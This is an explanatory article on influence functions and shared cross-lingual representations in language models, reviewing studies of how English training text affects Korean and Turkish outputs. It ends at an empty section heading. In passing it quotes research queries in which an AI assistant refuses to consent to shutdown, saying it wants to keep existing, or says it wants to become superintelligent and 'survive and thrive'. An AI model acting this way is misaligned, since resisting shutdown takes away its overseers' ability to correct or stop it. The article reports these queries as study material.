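# Shared concept representations across languages and the influence of training text in other languages

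## What are training-data influence and shared concept representations?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, after training on trillions of words, most of them usually English. Such models still answer questions in dozens of languages, and some of their output in Korean or Turkish appears to draw on English documents. Researchers study how this happens in two ways. They use training-data attribution to estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output, and they look inside models for representations that several languages share.

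A user might ask a model in Korean, 얼음은 왜 물에 뜨나요? ("Why does ice float on water?"), and the model might reply, in good Korean, that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid. The training data will contain far more English pages explaining this than Korean ones, and the English pages probably influenced the answer. But "ice" and 얼음 have no letters in common, so that influence cannot simply be copied wording.

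### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and single characters from a fixed list. Solar Open, a Korean and English model from Upstage, has a list of 196,608 tokens (Upstage Solar Team, *Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model does this on existing documents, so its predictions can be checked against the true next token. The loss on a document is the sum, over its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and 1% adds 4.6.

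The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it (102.6 billion in Solar Open). The gradient of the loss on a document lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. For each batch of text, training shifts each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient. A document's gradient therefore roughly describes how training on that document would change the model.

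The model passes text through a stack of layers before predicting the next token, and *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors at the same position and earlier ones, and adds it to the token's vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Solar Open has 48 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so it updates the 4,096-number vector for a token of the word 얼음 48 times before making a prediction from it.

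*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 90% of the training documents for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, were in English, compared with about 40% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted how many were in each language. For the two Llama 2 models they checked, this ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order). By this estimate, the open-weight models they examined were all trained on a much larger share of English than Common Crawl contains.

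Upstage's Solar Open is meant for Korean, but most of its pretraining text is English. Of the 19.7 trillion tokens in its corpus, 13.0 trillion are general English text and 1.1 trillion are general Korean, about twelve to one. Upstage had little choice, since Korean accounts for only 0.8% of the indexed web. Performance, however, does not fall in proportion to the data. Takase and Honda found that Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 96.0% in English and 84.4% in Swahili on one set of grade-school mathematics problems.

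### The influence function

To test directly whether an English page about ice helped with the Korean answer, one could delete the page, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether the answer became less probable. Doing this page by page would take a prohibitive amount of computation, as Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) points out. An influence function estimates the result without retraining, by calculating how a model's output would change if one training sequence had slightly more weight. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them up to models of 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They also found that English documents have more influence on Korean and Turkish outputs in larger models.

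The calculation starts from a query, meaning the prompt and completion whose training sources the researcher is looking for. Here the prompt is the Korean question and the completion is the Korean answer. Write $f(\theta)$ for the logarithm of the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the completion after the prompt, and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a training document $z$. Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to one document $z_m$ out of $N$. The best parameters become

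$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient of this whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, shows how the parameters shift: $d\theta^\star/d\epsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures its curvature. The chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a change in the query's log-probability:

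$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, with a minus sign because training moves against the gradient, gives the direction in which the English page would move the parameters. The inverse curvature rescales this movement. The page can shift the parameters only slightly where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the training data constrains them there, and further where the loss is flat. The query gradient then measures how much the resulting movement makes the Korean answer more probable.

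For example, if a model has a single parameter, with a query gradient of 2, a curvature of 4 and a training gradient of −1, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. Adding one more copy of the page means setting $\epsilon = 1/N$, so in a corpus of a million documents the log-probability of the answer would rise by about 0.0000005. Removing the page would lower it by the same amount. If the curvature were 40 instead of 4, both effects would be a tenth as large.

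Cross-lingual influence is this same number when the training document is in one language and the query is in another. The formula doesn't refer to words or languages, so an English page scores highly on a Korean query if and only if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that also makes the Korean answer more likely.

The derivation assumes that training reached a single best setting of the parameters. Large networks have many equally good settings, though, and developers normally stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as approximating how the Korean answer would change if the finished model were adjusted to do better on the page about ice, with a penalty for straying from its present parameters and from its present outputs on other text. They expect the scores to miss larger changes during training, such as a wholesale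 rearrangement of the model's representations. The formation of a concept shared by several languages might be such a change.

The curvature term also needs an approximation, because $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. For a layer with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives the size of the layer's matrix as $(d_{in}d_{out})^2$, or about 281 trillion entries when both dimensions are 4,096. The usual approximation is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one computed from the activations entering the layer and the other from the gradients at its output. It then keeps the directions that these two matrices define and re-estimates from data how strongly the loss curves along each. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026)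 uses EK-FAC to study how models learn grammar.

### Features and the shared concept space

An influence score connects a document to an output but doesn't show what the model computes in between. Studying that computation requires interpreting the model's activations. Individual units (neurons) are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) work instead with features. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to one recognisable property of the text. For instance, one group of features they found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku becomes active just before the model predicts the opposite of an adjective. The researchers concede that the notion of a feature is still imprecise.

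If some of the same features are active on "ice" and on 얼음, the Korean word for ice, the two languages share part of their representation. A shared concept space is a set of layers in which texts with the same meaning in different languages get similar activations. In such a layer, the activation for 얼음 would be closer to the activation for "ice" than to the one for 빵, the Korean word for bread. In the simplest version, which Dumas and colleagues state as a hypothesis to test, an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, and either part can change without the other changing.

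*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account that several research groups have proposed, in which early layers map the input language into the shared space, middle layers process concepts there, and late layers map the result into the output language. If this is right, the Korean question about ice would reach the middle layers in much the same form as an English one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concludes that a shared space may let Claude learn something in one language and use it when answering in another. Shared representations need not be identical, however. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the language a model learns alongside English changes where English concepts lie relative to one another.

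Similar activations do not prove that the model uses the similarity, but activation patching can test whether it does. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the activations at some layer, and then runs it on a second prompt while replacing the activations at that layer with the saved ones. Any change in the output must come from the saved activations. In an example from Körner and colleagues, the second prompt asks for the French translation of the Estonian word *seelik*, "skirt". The experimenters replace the activations for *seelik* with an average of those for "mill", taken from prompts that translate Spanish into English and Polish into Russian. If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the patch has changed the concept but not the output language, even though the source prompts contained no French. Separate Spanish and Polish representations of "mill" would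 not help the model produce the French word.

### Two meanings of "attribution"

The two lines of research use the word "attribution" differently. Training-data attribution traces an output back to documents. The "attribution graph" of Lindsey and colleagues maps the computation on one prompt, showing which features cause which others. An attribution graph for the question about ice might show features for freezing and density feeding into the Korean words of the answer. Because the graph would contain no documents, it could not show whether the model had learned the physics from an English encyclopedia or a Korean textbook. An influence score may identify the encyclopedia, but it does not show what the model learned from it.

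Influence can be computed for a component inside the model as well as for an answer, because the quantity $f$ in the influence formula can be anything that varies smoothly with the parameters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses this to trace interpretable units back to the training data that shaped them.

### Translated text and the main question

Parallel data is training text that shows explicitly how languages correspond by placing a passage next to its translation, such as "Ice floats on water" followed by 얼음은 물에 뜬다. Developers often deliberately add a small amount of it. EuroLLM, the mainly European-language model that Körner and colleagues study, saw parallel data throughout its pretraining. At first, this data mostly paired English with other languages, and later it covered many language pairs.

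*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) describes a plausible reason why training on translated sentence pairs should make a model's representations of different languages more similar, then tests it. While a model predicts the second sentence of a pair, its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, can draw on the first. Connecting 얼음 with "ice" makes the Korean half of a pair much easier to predict, so training strengthens the connection. Translation alignment is the similarity that a model learns from such pairs.

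The other possibility is abstraction, in which the model represents a property independently of wording or language because the same representation helps it predict text in many contexts. A model that represents the density of ice can better predict both English pages about icebergs and Korean pages about frozen rivers. One shared representation also uses fewer of the model's limited parameters than two separate ones would. The model could learn it even if the training text contained no translations.

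The main question is whether English text helps with the Korean answer because the model has formed a concept that is independent of language, or because translated text taught it to match Korean words with English ones. Anthropic takes influential documents that resemble a query only in theme as a sign that the model has acquired higher-level concepts. That inference is less secure across languages, because a model that had only learned to match words could also place 얼음 near "ice", and English pages about ice could then influence its Korean answers.

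It is also not enough to look at how much parallel data a developer added. Leino and Tiedemann point out that ordinary web text may contain translations that nobody added on purpose, even after filtering by language.

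## What did influence studies find about documents in other languages?

Most of the evidence comes from two 2023 studies. Grosse and colleagues scored the influence of English passages on Korean and Turkish outputs in models of four sizes. In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova examined which languages the most influential training examples came from when a multilingual classifier made a prediction. On one task, most of these examples were in languages other than that of the test sentence, except when the test sentence was in Korean.

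### The Korean and Turkish test

Grosse and colleagues studied the pretrained versions of the four models, which have 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One of the two English queries, "water", has the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". The other, "shutdown", is a dialogue in which a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. In the completion, the assistant refuses because it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". An assistant built on a larger model than any of the four wrote this reply. The scores therefore estimate which passages would make each of the four models more likely to give such a reply, but can't explain why the assistant gave it.

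For each model, the researchers searched millions of 512-token passages from the pretraining data and took the ten English passages with the most influence on each of two English queries. They then translated the queries by hand into Korean and Turkish and calculated the influence of the same English passages on the translated queries. Any influence that depended on shared English words should disappear, and what remains should come from something the model also uses when it writes Korean or Turkish.

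In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence grew gradually with model size, for both queries and in both languages, and Anthropic described it as getting "considerably stronger". The paper shows these results as grids of shaded cells without numbers, so readers cannot work out what fraction of a passage's influence remained after the query was translated, or whether the passages influenced the Korean query nearly as much as the English one in the 52-billion-parameter model.

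The rise does not seem to come from a general growth in influence scores. Grosse and colleagues use a scale on which a score of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. On other English queries, the top passages they print have lower scores in the largest model than in the smallest. The score drops from 0.681 to 0.126 for a query about an AI trading off helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 0.122 to 0.055 for one about measuring inflation. Individual English passages thus tend to matter less to English outputs as models grow, even though the ones in this test came to matter more to Korean and Turkish outputs.

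### Limits of the design

The experiment always starts from an English query. Grosse and colleagues did not search for the documents with the most influence on the Korean or Turkish versions, so it is unknown how the ten English passages would have ranked in such a search. A Korean chemistry page might have had ten times the influence of any of them. The experiment shows that English text has some effect on Korean output in large models, but it does not test whether English text has more effect than Korean text.

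The experiment also used only two queries and two target languages. Korean and Turkish are reasonable choices for a hard test, since neither is related to English and Korean has its own script. But without a German or Spanish version for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether influence crosses more easily between similar languages, or whether it does so in smaller models.

A more serious difficulty is that each model was tested on its own ten passages. For the shutdown query, the smallest model's top passages had little to do with machines or survival. One is about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another is about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and "has no right to continue existing". These passages are connected to the query by English wording, especially the phrase "continue existing". The Korean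 query does not contain that wording, so translation was bound to remove most of their influence.

For the same query, the largest model's influential passages include a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and another in which a man lost in the desert expects to die. These passages share few words with the English query, so translating the query reduces their influence less. Part of the cross-lingual trend may therefore come from a shift also seen within English, from passages that share the query's wording in small models to passages that share its theme in large ones, since translation changes the wording but keeps the theme.

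One could separate the two explanations by scoring the same ten passages in all four models and comparing each passage's influence on the Korean query with its influence on the English one. If the ratio of Korean to English influence rose with model size, the choice of passages could not be the reason.

This problem is less likely to affect the water query. For simple facts, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 100 passages often contained the needed information regardless of model size. The largest model's top passage for "water" is about hydrogen-powered cars and contains the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". The top English passages for both the small and large models therefore probably stated the fact, often in much the same words, but they influenced the translations only in the larger models. The water query is thus the better evidence of the two, although it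 is one short sentence about one fact.

The translated shutdown prompts also keep the English labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", so they aren't entirely in Korean or Turkish. A larger model might be more influenced by these labels than a small one, for instance by connecting them with English fiction about talking machines. The labels are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the water query has none and shows the same rise. The translations also differ in length, because the Turkish reply ends with an extra sentence repeating the assistant's wish to go on living and learning. Since the score depends on the probability of the entire completion, the Korean and Turkish rows aren't strictly comparable.

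### From shared words to shared themes

For many of the English queries, the most influential passages share wording with the query in small models and share its theme in large ones. This makes it more plausible that training text in one language also influences large models' output in another. One query is about how many hair clips a girl sold in two months. For the smallest model, one of the most influential passages comes from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up a lift. For the largest, the most influential passage is a worked trigonometry problem, and the next is a calculation of the average number of friends in a small group.

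Another query contains an absurd account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 passages all share keywords with the text, such as "Nickelback", but have no deeper connection with it. The largest model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. Grosse and colleagues also replaced the informative variable names in a Python search routine with single letters, and the largest model's top passages still included the same algorithm in Java, with ordinary names. Matching Python with Java is quite different from matching English with Korean, but both require the model to recognize the same content in different symbols.

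The researchers' own scans also showed influence in the opposite direction, from other languages to English. They paid crowdworkers to describe the top six passages for several queries. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", three of the six passages in the 6.4-billion-parameter model contained German or Italian text about inflation. Similar spelling weakens this evidence, because the German word for inflation is *Inflation* and the Italian word is *inflazione*. None of the six descriptions for the largest model mentions text in another language.

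### Where in the model the influence sits

EK-FAC treats the layers of a model as independent, so an influence score splits into one part for each layer:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nabla_\ell f^{\top}\,H_\ell^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell\mathcal{L}(z_m).$$

Here $\nabla_\ell$ is the gradient for the parameters of layer $\ell$ only, and $H_\ell$ is the approximate curvature for that layer. If a passage scores 0.10 in total and the middle third of the layers contributes 0.07, most of its estimated effect comes from changes to those layers. Grosse and colleagues include only the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms the activation at each position separately. They leave out the attention part, so the scores exclude any influence through its parameters.

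In the largest model, influence is spread almost evenly across the layers when averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 passages for each, but individual queries differ a good deal. For famous quotations and simple facts, including the "water" query, most of the influence is in the upper layers. For queries that involve mathematics, programming or translation, most of it is in the middle layers. The same is true of queries in which the assistant plays a character, though these also have some influence in the layers above and below.

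Grosse and colleagues then reranked the 10,000 passages with the most influence on a query, using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the inflation query, the top passages by the lower and upper layers both contain the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top passage by the middle layers describes a range of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, without using that phrase. For a query in which the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent and "survive and thrive", the upper layers pick out a business management text that contains "survive and thrive", and the middle layers pick out an essay on why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off.

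These results fit the account in which the middle layers process concepts and the outer layers process particular words. If that account also explains cross-lingual influence, English passages should influence the Korean and Turkish queries mainly through the middle layers. Grosse and colleagues report no layerwise scores for those queries. The water query would be an especially good test because its influence in English is concentrated in the upper layers, near where the model chooses output words. If only the conceptual part of that influence carries over to the Korean version, the same passages should have less influence in the upper layers and relatively more in the middle. Anthropic suggested using layerwise scores to connect influence with particular neurons and circuits.

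The closest available result is for a translation query, in which the prompt is a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog and the completion is its Mandarin translation. Influence is again concentrated in the middle layers, but the 100 most influential passages are mostly parallel data, meaning English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. This agrees with a pretraining experiment in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), where translation depended critically on the bilingual documents that made up less than 2% of the data, while other cross-lingual tasks depended on them little.

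The order of the two languages also matters. Grosse and colleagues report that influence fell by at least a factor of ten when they rearranged the influential passages to put the Mandarin first. The drop is smaller in the example they print, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scores 0.020, so the English half of the reversed passage adds very little. Their explanation is that a model processes the text it has already read in its lower layers and works out the wording of the next token in its upper layers. Training on Mandarin followed by English changes how the model reads Mandarin and writes English, which helps little with reading English and writing Mandarin. They found the same effect within English, where a passage that names a fictional president before giving the office has much less influence on a query that gives the office first.

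Middle-layer influence is weaker evidence of language-free knowledge because it depends on order. The influence for the frisbee query comes from the layers with the most abstract matches, but it still depends heavily on which language comes first. This dependence may partly reflect a limitation of the method, since Grosse and colleagues say full training could generalise across word order in ways the scores don't capture.

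### Ranking fine-tuning examples by language

Choenni and colleagues did what the Korean and Turkish test had left out, and searched the training examples in every language. They could afford to because they studied fine-tuning, a second and much shorter stage of training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. Their model was XLM-R base, which had already learned from text in many languages. They fine-tuned it separately for three tasks, each time with 2,000 examples in each of five languages:

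- **Inference** (English, French, German, Russian and Spanish): decide whether one sentence follows from another.
- **Paraphrase** (English, French, German, Korean and Spanish): decide whether two sentences with similar wording mean the same thing.
- **Reviews** (Chinese, English, French, German and Spanish): decide whether a product review is positive or negative.

In the inference and paraphrase tasks, the examples are translations of one another, so their content is the same in every language. Different customers wrote the reviews, each in their own language.

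To score the examples, the researchers used TracIn, a method that follows gradients over the course of training. It leaves out the curvature term of the influence function and adds up the match between two gradients at the end of each epoch, or pass through the training data:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{test})=\sum_{e=1}^{E}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{test},\theta_e)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_e).$$

The product is positive if the adjustment that lowers the loss on the training example $z$ also lowers it on the test example. But examples with unusually large gradients can dominate such a sum. With a related method, the researchers had noticed that Korean examples ranked highest suspiciously often. They therefore divided each gradient by its length, which turns each term into a cosine similarity between −1 and 1 that measures only whether the two gradients point the same way.

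The researchers scored all 10,000 training examples against 25 correctly classified test examples in each language, and looked at the top 100 for each. To check the rankings, they removed the top-ranked examples and fine-tuned the model again. Its confidence in the correct answers dropped, and on the paraphrase task the drop levelled off after about 100 examples were removed.

One Spanish test pair lists the societies that a man belongs to, in two different orders. The three training examples with the most positive influence are in German, English and French. The German one lists the languages that a woman speaks, and the other two are translations of each other and list the sponsors of a festival. In all three, as in the test pair, the second sentence reorders a list without changing its meaning. The examples with the most negative influence also reorder names, but the new order changes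 who is whose father. So the ranking reflects something more specific than similar vocabulary, across four languages.

Each language generally relied more on its own examples than on those of any other single language, but examples from the other four also made up a large part of the top 100. Languages relied on their own examples about 10% more in the product review task, where no translations were available, than in the other two tasks. Translated training sets therefore explain part of the sharing, but much of it remains without them. French and Spanish relied most on each other in both the paraphrase and review tasks, as one might expect of related languages.

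Choenni and colleagues also tested whether a model relies on data in other languages only when it has little in the test language. They doubled the paraphrase examples for one language at a time, so that it made up a third of the training set. For every language except Korean, more than half of the 100 most influential training examples still came from the other four languages. Predictions also relied less on examples in their own language after the second epoch of training.

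Korean was consistently the outlier, relying mainly on its own examples and supplying on average only about 13% of the top examples for the paraphrase task. Even this figure may overstate how much Korean and European languages influence each other, because only about 11% of those Korean examples were written entirely in the Korean alphabet. The rest contained other scripts, typically names such as "Juan" left in Latin letters. Shared names could connect the examples, just as the phrase "continue existing" connected the smallest model's passages to the shutdown query.

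Because the training sets were translated, Choenni and colleagues could check whether influential examples from other languages repeated what the model already got from the test language or added something new. On the inference task, about 60% of the influential examples from other languages were translations of influential examples in the test language. On the paraphrase task, the figure was between 43% and 46% for the European languages and 31% for Korean. They suggest that inference depends mostly on content, which is the same in every language, while judging paraphrases requires some knowledge of grammar, which differs between languages.

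Translations rarely took the place of missing examples, which suggests that influence depends on more than content. The researchers retrained the paraphrase model without any Korean examples and looked at which training examples now influenced its Korean predictions. Accuracy was still 74%, and the model now drew on several other languages. But only 5% of the new top examples were translations of the Korean ones that had mattered before, and only 4% of the top examples from other languages reappeared. For Spanish, the figures were 14% and 13%. Some of this turnover may be noise, since two training runs on identical data could also produce different rankings. Still, it suggests that a list of influential documents depends heavily on the rest of the training data and is a poor guide to which documents a model needed.

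The ranking of languages also depends on how the scores are summarised. Averaged over all 2,000 training examples per language, English had more influence on German paraphrase predictions than German did (0.256 against 0.244), but among the top 100 examples, German came first. Choenni and colleagues conclude that most training examples have little influence on a given prediction, so an average over all of them mainly describes those examples.

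Their results do not apply directly to the Korean answer about ice. A classifier chooses between the same two labels, "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase", in every language, so a German example and a Spanish one can push the model towards the same label. A chatbot has to produce Korean words, and the researchers expect less sharing in text generation. XLM-R had also learned from many languages before fine-tuning, and any shared representations it had were probably formed then. The study shows that fine-tuning uses them, but not which pretraining documents produced them. It covers only one model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

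### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the size comparison on recent models, or a study that ranks a model's pretraining documents by language for queries in several languages. The evidence that cross-lingual influence grows with scale still consists of two queries and four models from 2023. Grosse and colleagues reported that the largest of these models was far smaller than the leading models of the time.

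One likely reason is the amount of computation required. To reduce it, attribution studies often score only documents that share words with the query, as Grosse and colleagues did in some of their experiments. If the query is in Korean, this filter discards nearly all the English documents, which are the ones of interest. Without the filter, researchers have to compute a gradient for every candidate document, which for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as training the model.

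The more recent studies that come closest do not measure the influence of training text across languages. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which describes language models for teaching African languages, applies TracIn to fine-tuning data and finds that most examples help. However, it averages each example's score over the whole validation set, so the scores cannot show whether examples in one language help with another. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) compares documents by language to see which ones cause a model to make a given statement. But these documents are supplied in the prompt, so a preference for English ones would reflect how the model uses its sources, not what it learned from in training.

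Training experiments can test the effect of a whole language directly, without estimating the influence of single documents. In one experiment in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on text in more than 1,800 languages, excluding English. They varied the share of text in the less common languages from 6% to 33%. The loss on English text fell with more training text in widely used languages and rose with more in rarer ones. This suggests that pages in languages such as French or German can improve a model's English. Some of the improvement may also have come from English itself, since pages in widely used languages often contain English phrases and quotations that a language filter would let through.

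## Why would a document in one language change predictions in another?

Training on an English page can affect a Korean answer only through parameters the model uses for both. The size of the effect in a given layer depends on how similar the two texts' activations are, and on whether similar changes to the layer's output would improve the model's predictions on both texts.

### What a layer's gradient consists of

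Most of a model's parameters are in weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming activation $a$ into an output $s=Wa$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the $j$th number in $a$ and adds the result to the $i$th number in $s$, so raising that weight slightly raises $s_i$ in proportion to $a_j$. Write $d$ for the error signal, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in $s$ increased. The loss then changes with $W_{ij}$ at the rate $d_i a_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is the table of all these products, known as the outer product of $d$ and $a$:

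$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=d\,a^{\top}.$$

Now take one token of an English page, with activation $a$ and error signal $d$, and one token of the Korean answer, with $a'$ and $d'$. Leaving curvature aside for the moment, the influence of the first on the second is the inner product of their gradients, which splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{i,j} d_i a_j\,d'_i a'_j=(a\cdot a')(d\cdot d').$$

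If either factor is zero, no influence passes through this layer, however large the other factor is. (The minus sign in the influence formula has gone because a lower loss on the answer means a higher log-probability.)

The first factor compares how the model has represented the two texts so far. The second also depends on the later layers, because training computes $d$ by working backwards from the prediction. Suppose the next word is "dense" after "ice is less" on the English page, and 밀도 ("density") in the Korean answer. Both activations may represent floating ice, but training on the English page raises the probability of an English word. It helps the Korean answer through a middle layer only if the same change in that layer's output would also lead the later layers to produce 밀도 in a Korean sentence.

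Similar activations can make influence harmful as well as helpful. An English page claiming that ice is denser than water would produce much the same activations as a correct page but roughly opposite error signals, so training on it would make the Korean answer less probable. Influence could also be positive if the activations and the error signals both had negative inner products, but this should be rare. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, found in several families of models that activations mostly have positive inner products, even when the texts are unrelated. Whether an influence is positive or negative therefore depends mainly on the error signals.

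Some evidence suggests that making activations more similar does not by itself produce compatible learning signals. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examines encoders, which are models that represent text instead of continuing it. It compares the gradient of an objective that aligns representations across languages with the gradients of two ordinary tasks. The gradients mostly agreed when the task was to classify sentences, but they were often close to perpendicular, and sometimes opposed, when the task was to label each word's part of speech.

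A whole document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so its influence on an answer is the sum of the product over every pair of document and answer tokens. A 500-token English page and a 20-token Korean answer give 10,000 pairs in each layer. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading much into a single token's share of the influence, because its activation already contains information from earlier tokens and its error signal contains information from later ones. Cross-lingual influence rises with model size, which could come from more similar activations, more similar error signals or both, since a total score doesn't separate them.

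### A worked example

Suppose an activation in a middle layer is the sum of a concept part, with a squared length of 4, and a language part, with a squared length of 1. The concept part is the same in English and Korean. The English and Korean language parts are orthogonal to each other and to the concept part. The activations for two English tokens that express the same concept then have an inner product of 4 + 1 = 5. If one token is English and the other is Korean, the inner product is 4, or 80% as large.

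The error signals reduce the cross-lingual influence further. If their inner product across languages is half what it is within one language, the influence through this layer is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the same-language influence.

In an early layer, which is closer to the words, the two parts might have the opposite sizes, with a squared length of 1 for the concept and 4 for the language. Two English tokens still have an inner product of 5, but an English and a Korean token have an inner product of 1. The ratio is 0.2, and with the same error signals, the influence across languages falls to 0.1 of the influence within one language. So a model could have substantial cross-lingual influence in its middle layers and very little in its early ones, even though each layer represents the concept to some degree.

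Real activations only partly fit this picture. *DePass* (2025) splits the activations in an intermediate layer into the directions a classifier uses to identify the language and everything orthogonal to them. The orthogonal part leads to factual words such as "Dutch" and "Holland", largely regardless of the input language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) supports the early-layer case. It finds that each language occupies its own relatively low-dimensional space in the first and last few layers, which is especially clear for Japanese and Korean.

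Languages also remain distinguishable in the middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports separate clusters for three languages in layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, although they are less distinct than in layer 16. Such clusters can form even when the language part is small. In the middle-layer example above, the concept part is four times the size of the language part. If concepts average out over many sentences, a Spanish sentence would be at a squared distance of 4 from the Spanish average and 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 from the French average, so the sentences would still cluster by language.

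A greater problem is that the example assumes all sentences in a language share one fixed language part. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's activation for a mathematics problem changes when the problem is translated, using eleven languages. They then looked for the ten directions that best separate the languages' average activations. These directions explained least in layers a little past the middle of each of the four models, where they accounted for only 24% to 45% of the change on one set of problems. After the researchers removed these directions, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time. Translation changes wording and tokens as well as language, and may change how the model represents the mathematics. Much of the difference between an English and a Korean activation is therefore probably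 specific to the sentence.

### What the curvature correction changes

The influence function also divides by curvature, which matters here because it does not shrink all directions equally. The two small matrices from which EK-FAC builds its approximation act on the two factors separately. One, $A$, is the average of $aa^{\top}$ over training tokens, and the other, $S$, is the corresponding average for error signals. Before EK-FAC's final re-estimation, which mixes the factors slightly, the influence of one token on another is

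$$\left(a^{\top}A^{-1}a'\right)\left(d^{\top}S^{-1}d'\right).$$

Directions in which activations are usually large therefore get less weight. Suppose the curvature in the example's middle layer is 4 along the language directions and 1 along the concept directions. The same-language similarity becomes 4/1 + 1/4 = 4.25, the cross-language similarity stays at 4, and the ratio rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. The correction has more effect in the early layer, where the same curvatures raise the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5. If the two curvatures were swapped, the middle layer's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

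The language directions probably have the higher curvature, because an English text has the English part on every token but the concept of ice on very few. In a corpus that is two-thirds English, an English part with a squared length of 1 would average about 0.67 along its direction. An ice part with a squared length of 4 that appears on one token in 10,000 would average 0.0004. Grosse and colleagues add a constant to every curvature, which prevents such rare directions from dominating the score. Korean text is rarer than English, so the correction probably shrinks the Korean part less than the English one. Korean pages would then keep more of their advantage over English ones when the query is in Korean.

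Measurements on real models partly support this. Punglia and colleagues chose the ten directions in which activations varied most, without using language labels. These captured about as much of the change from translation as the directions chosen to separate languages, and slightly more in two of the four models (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). Differences between languages therefore lie partly along high-variance directions, but most of the difference lies elsewhere, where the correction should shrink it less. The rise from 0.8 to 0.94 is best taken as an illustration of the mechanism.

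Correcting for curvature can change which documents appear influential. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve ways of scoring fine-tuning documents, using seven models and five datasets. When they added curvature to a gradient method, the new full ranking of documents was almost uncorrelated with the original, although the two sets of scores still contained much of the same information about which of two documents ranked higher.

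In their comparison, scores based only on a model's activations predicted which of two documents a gradient method would rank higher no more than about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This weak result is expected from the factorisation, because activation similarity is only one of the two factors. The scores used the final layer, and the experiment did not compare languages, so activations from the middle layers might do better. But finding that "ice" and 얼음 have similar activations does not establish that English pages about ice influence Korean answers about it.

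### A direct and a diffuse channel

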